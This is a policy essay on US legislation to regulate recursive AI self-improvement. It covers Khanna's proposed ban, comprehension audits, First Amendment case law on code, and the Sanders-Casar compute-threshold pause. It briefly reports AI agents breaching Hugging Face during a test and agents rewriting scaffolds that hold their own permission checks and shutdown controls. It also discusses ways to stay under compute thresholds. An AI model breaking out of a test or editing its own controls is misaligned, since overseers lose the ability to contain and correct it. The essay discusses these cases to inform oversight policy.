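AI also changes too quickly for the usual pace of review. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost sixfold during such a review. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), long training runs currently take three months or more, and improved models can go straight back into research. Mark and Scher, who favor approval regulation, concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

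Under Khanna's ban, a company would have to keep waiting if the agency did nothing, so a slow or underfunded agency could prolong the ban without making any decision. By contrast, a drug developer may start human trials 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA objects, and Amodei's waiting period would end by itself unless the agency extended it. Khanna's ban makes the company persuade the agency, as supporters want, but it also gives the agency a lot of power. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, warn that a government could use poorly designed controls to slow every company except a favored one.

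### Which activities count as self-improvement?

Khanna has given different descriptions of the AI he wants to ban. In a video on September 12, he spoke of AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability", according to the L.A. Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Two weeks later, he told NBC that he meant AI that people no longer train, or "AI that can train itself". He added that nobody can build this yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

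Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the passage. As with the companies' rival definitions, the ban's effect would depend on how the law defined the term. It would stop current work under Amodei's usage but nothing yet under Khanna's.

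The table applies five possible definitions to five activities. "Changes itself" is the literal meaning of self-modification, and "AI helps build later AI" is close to OpenAI's usage. "AI trains AI without people" follows Khanna's NBC interview. "Changes its own goals or controls" comes from the other half of his ban. The last column covers any AI contribution to frontier model training that no person has reviewed.

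| Activity | Changes itself | AI helps build later AI | AI trains AI without people | Changes its own goals or controls | Unreviewed AI work on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time compiler | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Automated tuning of training settings | No | If the tuner counts as AI | No | No | If the tuner counts as AI |
| Agent that rewrites its own scaffold | Yes | Yes | No | If the scaffold contains the controls | No |
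| Model that drafts its successor's training code, with human review | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same, without review | No | Yes | Only if people do nothing else | If the successor counts as the same model | Yes |

Khanna's wording applies only to models, so it doesn't ban the just-in-time compilers in web browsers. But AI developers also use just-in-time compilers to speed up models, and a faster model can do more research in a day. A court might have to decide whether the compiler is part of the model.

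Automated tuning is a harder case. For many years, programs have tuned training settings by trying many values and keeping the best, and nobody reviews every value. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the parameters. A professor interviewed for Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, described the path to automated AI research as "essentially a humongous search" through choices of this kind. As models take over deciding what to try, tuning gradually turns into research, so a blanket exemption for tuning could become a large loophole.

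The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its scaffold but did not change the model's parameters. The experiment would have been legal if "model" in the law means the parameters, but if it means the whole system, a small group of researchers would have needed federal approval to edit the code around a model they were renting. Because the agency would focus on four companies, it might not regulate such a group, but it might not regulate Meta either.

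The ban on changing containment or shutdown controls works better here. An agent's scaffold may contain its permission checks and time limits as well as its tools. A rule could let the agent rewrite its tools but not those checks and limits, and an inspector could see whether the files containing them had changed.

The literal definition of self-improvement misses the case that matters most, a model writing its successor's training code. A broader definition that included any AI help with later AI would cover this case, but it would also cover most of what frontier companies do. Chan and colleagues note that Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code. Such a ban would require programmers to write code by hand again. Some people who want a pause might welcome that, but Khanna says he wants to ban something that does not exist yet.

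A ban on unreviewed work would not affect most of this. It would also fit a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". But approval can involve very little scrutiny. Even when Claude leads a research task at Anthropic, a person supervises and approves the results, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person does not have to understand them. They also quote an OpenAI researcher's estimate that people were still reading the code only one or one and a half generations of models ago.

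The workload makes this worse. Code per engineer at Anthropic has increased eightfold, so a careful review that used to take an hour a day would now take a full working day. A company could satisfy a loosely worded review requirement by paying someone to approve changes without reading them.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to deal with this. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defense. Between them they must know the design and the code thoroughly, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry fully understands. If they fail, they must stop developing that work and anything that depends on it until they fix the problem.

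The audits, which are only a proposal so far, would give the law a better test of review than a signature, because an auditor could check a sample of a company's work without reading all of it. But they would not show that the work was safe, because researchers can understand a training method well and still be wrong about how the resulting model will behave.

### Researchers' doubts about a red line

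Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when AI crosses them.

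Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them, including how to specify the limit. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. For instance, a benchmark score is easy to write into law, but a model could score below the limit and still speed up research, or score above it and change little.

A researcher at a frontier company also had doubts about enforcement, saying it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. One objection was that self-improvement has no clear boundary, since even compiler optimization could count. Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That worry is more serious for a worldwide ban on self-modifying software than for a license that applies to four companies with auditors already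 inside.

A former frontier-company researcher said that a red line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless. Another researcher expected that AI might cross a near-term threshold without much consequence. Anthropic had already crossed at least one obvious threshold by May 2026, when AI was writing most of its code. This has not caused a catastrophe, but METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the change was not trivial.

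Almost all participants favored more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. They suggested more outside visibility into internal deployment and mandatory reports on how far AI research is automated. But one former researcher at a frontier AI company also saw the appeal of a crude rule, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

The survey is more useful for these arguments than for its percentages. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues had Claude help sort the answers into the categories they counted. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration in 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

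### Why supporters can live with an imprecise term

Supporters of a ban can reply that many laws use imprecise terms and leave an agency to refine them. US drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and for decades the FDA generally took this to mean two well-controlled trials. Mark and Scher argue that Congress could give an AI agency similarly flexible powers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a compute threshold that a new secretary would adjust every year. Under Khanna's bill, the agency could exempt compilers, allow agents to change their tools but not their controls, and forbid unreviewed changes to training code. It could then revise these rules as practice changed.

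This is a good reply, because precise wording can fail too. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules within 90 days to settle many of the details. But the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. Although an agency can clarify vague terms in a law, it can't override an explicit exclusion.

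In 2024, US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so Congress would have to say explicitly that the agency may define self-improvement. Criminal law also requires fair warning of what is illegal, so employees who might go to prison for deploying an unauthorized system need to know which systems need authorization. Whether a license for writing code would violate free speech is a separate question.

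The ban in Khanna's proposal seems to begin before the agency has written any rules, so companies couldn't yet find out whether their tuning programs were legal. The law would need a temporary definition until the rules exist. A ban on unreviewed AI work on frontier models, with an exemption for ordinary tuning, seems the best of the five.

Even a well-drafted version would struggle to become law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing into regulation would lose the race to China, and an executive order from President Trump rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Democrats have since won both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities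 at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate at least, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

Bills that aim to measure self-improvement instead of banning it may have better prospects. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on frontier AI, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers to estimate how much work AI completes without human review, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from its sponsor's office. These bills also have to define human involvement, but misclassifying a project in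 a report would only make the statistics slightly wrong, whereas under a ban the same mistake could stop the project or let a dangerous one continue. The estimates would also help a future licensing agency decide how much human review to require.

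## Bernstein v. Department of Justice: when a license for code restricts speech

Khanna's agency would license the training and deployment of AI models, and both consist largely of writing and running code. US courts have treated some code as speech, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. The main precedent on licensing software comes from a 1990s dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them.

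### A license to publish four pages of code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. US export rules restricted encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short string that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and he made his point by building Snuffle around a hash function. He described it in an academic paper and in less than four printed pages of source code, the form of a program that people write and read. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it told him that Snuffle was a munition and that even the paper needed an export license. It dropped the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

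Putting code on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could read it there, but a printed book containing the same code generally needed no license. After the Commerce Department took over licensing in 1996, officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

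In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held 2–1 that this licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. Less than five months later, in September, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and its order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. In January 2000, the government began letting people post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they told officials where it was, and the rehearing never took place.

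The 1999 opinion therefore binds no court, although judges still discuss its reasoning. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* treats the trial judge's 1997 ruling for Bernstein as the leading case on encryption and speech.

### What courts demand of a licensing scheme

A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Judges distrust it because an official with unlimited discretion can suppress views he dislikes without anyone noticing, and because people who need his approval start to censor themselves. The Ninth Circuit panel had evidence of such self-censorship. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they had good reason not to voice complaints about the export process, because they were at the regulators' mercy.

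To forbid a publication on national security grounds, the government must show that the publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not show this for a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher cite a rare success in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published the material. In Bernstein's case, the government did not try to argue that publication would cause such damage.

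A license is easier to defend than an outright ban if it comes with safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, set out three:

1. The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. A rejected applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a court.
3. To keep the speech blocked, the censor must go to court and prove the case there.

The law must also give officials definite criteria. The export rules had vague criteria, no firm deadline and no court review. Those defects were enough to invalidate the rules, so the panel did not decide whether the censor must always go to court, a question on which Supreme Court justices have disagreed.

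General laws that only occasionally affect speech don't need these safeguards. For example, a city can require building permits, even though an official could delay a newspaper's printing plant by withholding one. The panel thought the export rules were different because they routinely subjected scientists' writing to a censor's review.

### What code expresses and what it does

The government argued that it was regulating what encryption code does, regardless of any ideas the code might convey. The panel replied that people write source code to be read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. It reasoned that if any practical function removed protection, the government could also censor spoken commands to a computer. But the panel stressed that much software is not expressive. It gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, because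 Snuffle did not involve any.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people who obtained it wanted to run it, not discuss it. In his view, Bernstein might still have had a good claim about his own academic work, but not one that invalidated the rules for everyone.

Later courts have mostly argued about how much weight to give this practical function. In the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It would consider what the code does when deciding whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it, under a test called intermediate scrutiny. That test requires an important government interest and harms that are "real, not merely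 conjectural". The export rules had just changed, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge without applying the test.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs so people can copy them. The Second Circuit (2001) agreed that code can be speech. It rejected a comparison with recipes because a cook has to read a recipe, decide to follow it and do the work, while a program can take effect around the world at the click of a mouse. The court upheld the law against distributing DeCSS because it targeted what the program did.

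The court also considered whom a programmer is addressing. Code written for another programmer can be speech, and messages to a program's user sometimes are, but instructions to a computer never are. In an earlier case, the same court had let the government require the sellers of a currency futures program to register, because they had told customers to follow, without thinking, its instructions on when to trade.

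The newest appellate ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), gives programmers less protection. Defense Distributed challenged a ban on distributing files for 3D-printing guns to people without a manufacturer's license. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. It said judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. The company lost because it had not explained what its files communicated or which of them the ban covered. In September, a federal judge in Delaware upheld a similar ban because of a lack of evidence that the code was expressive, according to CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional*.

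Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement among the appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, docket, 2026). By early December, the justices had not announced whether they would take the case.

### Four possible rules for self-modifying AI

Of the four possible rules, a ban on research into self-modifying AI would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Research includes reading, writing and discussing ideas. Because the ban would single out one subject, it would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. Adding a deadline or an appeal would not help, because there would be no license to apply for. A ban on running certain experiments would be much easier to defend.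 Researchers could still publish a theory of how an agent might train its successor, but they could not run an agent that does so.

Requiring a license to publish self-modifying code comes closest to Bernstein's case. Zhang and colleagues released the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine alongside a scientific paper, so they could probably show that it communicates ideas, even under the Third Circuit's approach. But the government would have a stronger argument that the code is functional than it had against Bernstein. Snuffle could not encrypt anything as published because Bernstein had left out the hash function, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can start rewriting itself once somebody connects it to a model. Congress could also add the safeguards that the export rules lacked. The license requirement would be open to challenge, but it might survive if it were carefully drafted.

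A duty to report self-modifying code doesn't stop anyone from speaking, so it is not a prior restraint. But it forces companies to speak, which the First Amendment also limits. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a business, and the 2000 encryption rules replaced a license with a notice. Requirements to report opinions are legally riskier. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer would have a weaker objection to reporting how much AI-written code it had used without human review.

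A license requirement for running self-modifying code on a large cluster is the rule least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Running a program means giving instructions to a computer, which the Second Circuit says is never protected. A threshold based on the number of chips would also work much like a building permit, since it would apply regardless of the code's content.

A developer could still object that the cluster produces a language model, which people use to write. Paper and ink are not speech either, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on them that fell on a few large newspapers. A developer could compare a license that applied only to language models to that tax. A license that covered every computation above a certain size would be easier to defend in court, but it would also apply to weather forecasting.

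Automation weakens the developer's case further. If a model writes its successor's training code and no person reads it before it runs, it is hard to say who is communicating an idea to whom. A company that objected to the ban on unreviewed AI work would have to argue that such code was human expression. The ban, which is the best of the five definitions considered for Khanna's bill, would therefore also be one of the easier ones to defend.

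### Can approval regulation survive?

In their 2025 paper, Mark and Scher argue that the government can require approval before a company trains or releases a model. They say the algorithms for training and running a model are probably speech, since engineers write them and discuss them with one another. The parameters probably are not, because nobody communicates by reading trillions of numbers. The text that people produce with a model is probably their own protected speech.

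They then distinguish requiring approval from imposing secrecy. If the government classified AI research, as it does research on nuclear weapons, it would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard, and they doubt that speculative risks would meet it. An approval requirement works like a license, so it can survive if it has clear criteria, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government must justify any refusal. They argue that even under strict scrutiny, preventing catastrophic misuse could be a compelling interest. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups, even about peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

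The paper gets several things about Bernstein wrong. Snuffle was an encryption program, but the paper describes it as a tool for finding security flaws. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its own opinion; the government did not, as the paper says, withdraw the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. The most important error is the claim that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected, because the paper compares a model's parameters to object code. The panel left open whether object code is protected, and the Second Circuit held that even object code can be speech when programmers read it. The paper's conclusion about parameters is still plausible under the Third Circuit's approach, since people mostly use parameters by running them. But a developer that published a model so that scientists could study its internals would have a better claim to protection than the paper allows.

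A bigger problem is who bears the burden of proof. Approval regulation puts it on the company, but the safeguards Mark and Scher list require the government to justify a refusal. Neither side can yet prove its case reliably, so whichever side bears the burden will often lose.

Two Supreme Court cases might let an AI licensing law omit some of the *Freedman* safeguards. In 1990, three justices said that a licensing agency need not go to court first if applicants have every reason to sue. AI companies certainly would have that incentive. In 2002, the Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rule did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The Court still required definite standards and effective court review. An AI license limited to functions such as hacking or self-copying might qualify for this second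 exception, but one that judged what a model says about politics would not.

*Holder* may also help less than Mark and Scher suggest. The ban in that case covered teaching for named foreign groups, which is different from releasing a model to the public, and the Court stressed that Americans could still speak independently about those groups. The government would have to show that the danger was real. When their paper appeared in September 2025, Mark and Scher could say that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential. The agents' attack on Hugging Face has since given the government a concrete example, though it fell far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

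Recent rulings nevertheless support their conclusion more than their reasoning. Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, and the Third Circuit would exclude some software from First Amendment protection altogether. Whether AI output counts as speech is less settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

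Congress would have to create the license. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has that authorization for frontier AI in general. They also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defense.

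The legislators would then have to decide what happens when the agency is late. Khanna's open-ended ban and Amodei's waiting period, which the agency could keep extending, would have the same defect as the old export rules to the extent that they covered speech. A firm deadline would make either proposal easier to defend in court, but an agency that had not finished testing a model by then would have to find grounds to refuse it or let the company go ahead.

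## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a pause set by training compute

A rule based on the number of operations a computer performs avoids much of this First Amendment problem, because it applies regardless of the code's content. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, uses such a rule. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities. It would also halt work on the largest models until a new federal department had written safety rules.

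### What the bill bans and what it pauses

Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

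The definition has already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks. Chatbots now on sale arguably do that. The newer wording is narrower but still hard to apply in time, because nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then the developer has broken the ban.

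The pause would apply to advanced AI systems, which The Standard reports the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). Companies also couldn't deploy systems they had not yet released. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it publicly.

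The pause has no end date. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it took over existing agencies. Major federal rules often take more than a year to write. The condition for ending the pause also creates odd incentives. A president who wanted faster AI would have to quickly staff a department they opposed, while one who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving jobs there empty.

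The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property.

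Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is easier to prove than the knowing violation that Khanna's bill would punish. An engineer who planned a training run just under the compute limit and let it exceed that limit could be found reckless.

### How to count a training run

Developers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

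A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

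just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the pause would apply.

An inspector who doesn't trust the company's figures can estimate the training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip since 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. The AI Kill Switch Act's limit of $100 million in computing is about seven times as high.

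For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the bill's limit. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, wrongly suggesting that the pause covered the model.

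A law also has to define which operations count as training. Reinforcement learning uses compute to produce the attempts a model learns from, and having another model write training examples uses compute too. A company near the limit would want to exclude both from its total.

### Why lawmakers chose compute, and where 10²⁵ came from

Training compute is one of the few relevant facts about a model that developers know before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. It also roughly tracks capability. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that language models' prediction errors fall predictably as training compute grows. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold exempts most of the software industry without requiring lawmakers to define self-improvement, the task that makes Khanna's ban so hard to draft.

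The thresholds reflect the state of AI in 2023. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The European Union chose 10²⁵ for its AI Act, low enough to include GPT-4. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, a threshold higher than any model then known had reached. The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) gives this figure as operations per second, which would take about 100 billion H100s, but the order counted the total for the whole run.

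President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later proposals kept the number, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill. The bill would also create a federal program to assess, among other things, whether AI systems might modify themselves to get around human control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

Sanders and Casar picked the lower figure, even though Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Anyone can download its parameters, but without an exemption the pause would make it illegal for a university lab to fine-tune the model, even though it is more than two years old and smaller, newer models outperform it.

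### Capability that the count leaves out

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that this requirement had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 3.5 × 10²⁴ in a year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two. If the 100-billion-parameter model in the example were trained a year from now, it would still be legal, but it would match a model that needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations today. Automated AI research could speed this up. If the requirement halved every four months, it would fall by a factor of eight each year.

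Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's answers, also gets around the limit. In January 2025, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1, and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. The Qwen model had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, so the total would have been below 10²⁵ even under a law that added the teacher's training to the student's.

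Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training. Training the example model on another 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what it took to build. This could teach it a dangerous skill without bringing its total compute near the limit. During the pause, the bill would bar any fine-tuning of a covered system, however little compute it took, but it would not stop anyone from fine-tuning a model that started below the limit.

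A model can also do better work if it gets more compute while it runs, for instance by reasoning longer or making many attempts and keeping the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a company ran 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic reported in September, on the example model, and each produced 100 tokens a second. In less than six months, they would use more compute than the model's training run, and none of it would count toward the threshold.

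All this limits how far the pause could slow recursive self-improvement (RSI). The bill caps the compute behind each model, not a company's total, so a company could use its idle chips for thousands of small experiments run by models it had already released. If those experiments found better algorithms, the first large run after the pause could use all of them at once. The company might also keep using an unreleased model for research, if "deployed" means only public deployment. The pause would still delay the company, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and nobody could find out which until large runs were legal again.

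### Would a bar on modification cover a scaffold?

An agent that rewrites only its scaffold uses no training compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine used plenty of compute to run its frozen model while improving itself, but none of it counts as training compute under the bill. Only the bill's prohibition on modifying an advanced AI system could apply to it.

Whether it does depends on what "system" means. If it includes the model's tools, memory and instructions as well as the model itself, an agent that gives itself a new file editor has modified the system. So has an engineer who fixes a typo in a chatbot's instructions, or a company that patches a security hole in the code around a model. Under this reading, the pause would stop most maintenance of AI products already on the market, a strange result for a bill about superintelligence.

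A court would more likely read the bar narrowly. The definition depends on how much compute was used to train a system, and developers don't train scaffolds. Judges also tend to interpret a word in a list by its neighbors, and "modified" appears beside "trained" and "fine-tuned", which both involve changing a model's parameters. Judges usually avoid readings that make a word redundant, but "modified" would not be redundant under this reading, because it could cover merging two models or deleting some of a model's parameters to make it smaller. If a criminal law remains ambiguous, courts are supposed to favor the defendant.

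Even under the broad reading, many people couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. Zhang and colleagues rented Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, which has not published the model's training compute. Outside estimates put it above 10²⁵, but a small group that relied on a wrong estimate would risk prison. The law could require developers to tell their customers whether a model is covered.

Another provision of the bill fits self-modification better. Roll Call reports that it would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the press release, he lists AI that develops new AI "instead of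 humans" among the capabilities the bill would halt.

This provision depends on what a system can do, so it could apply to a model of any size. The capacity it covers, modifying one's own functions, is common. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple first agent had it, and almost any coding agent would have it if its user let it edit its own files. Taken literally, the provision would ban coding agents that millions of people use, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

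Like any literal ban on self-modification, it also does not cover a model that writes its successor's training code. The pause would still stop the training if the successor needs 10²⁵ operations, but if it needs 9 × 10²⁴, the government would have to rely on Casar's broader description, provided the bill's wording supports it.

The narrower rule suggested for Khanna's ban would let an agent rewrite its tools but not its permission checks or shutdown controls. This rule would suit scaffolds better and would need no compute threshold, but violations on thousands of private computers would be very hard to find.

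### A first filter, adjusted every year

Defenders of compute thresholds know about most of these gaps. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, which would rely on tests of what the models can do. Some mistakes are acceptable in such a filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and testing, and regulators can use other methods to look for dangerous small models that it misses.

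After the pause, the Sanders-Casar bill would work somewhat like this, because the department would review plans and test models. During the pause, however, exceeding the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ would itself be the offense, so a harmless model above the threshold would be illegal even though a more capable one below it would be legal.

The annual adjustment would help account for better algorithms, but the secretary would have to decide what to hold constant. To keep covering the same level of capability, the secretary would have to lower the threshold by about two-thirds a year if the compute requirement halves every eight months. The cheapest covered training run would then cost $5 million after one year and less than $2 million after two, even if chips got no cheaper. If the requirement halved every four months, the cost after two years would be about $220,000, which many university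 labs could afford. To regulate only the largest companies, the secretary would have to raise the threshold as those companies build bigger models, and increasingly capable systems would fall below it.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Her criticism applies most strongly to a threshold that stays in law for years. The annual adjustment partly answers it, but can't keep up with a method that makes small models much better in a month, or with a scaffold that needs no training. The department would need the power to review a model below the threshold when tests showed that it was dangerous.

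The threshold is still useful for stopping the biggest training runs. A company that wants to train a model with 100 times the permitted compute cannot easily disguise the run as a small one, and the developers most likely to build superintelligence first are probably the ones with the most chips.

### The dispute over stopping

Sanders says it is irresponsible to let company leaders make AI more advanced if they admit they are losing control of it. The sponsors point to models that have hacked into computers and to the automation of AI research. Casar objects to companies setting their own limits based on how much risk they will tolerate, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

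Some of the companies' employees agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the present path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. A few endorsements are little evidence of what most of their colleagues believe.

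The bill would slow large-scale training more than Amodei's plan would. Its pause on large runs could last much longer than the roughly four months that Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to add, and no company would have to worry that its American rivals were training bigger models during it.

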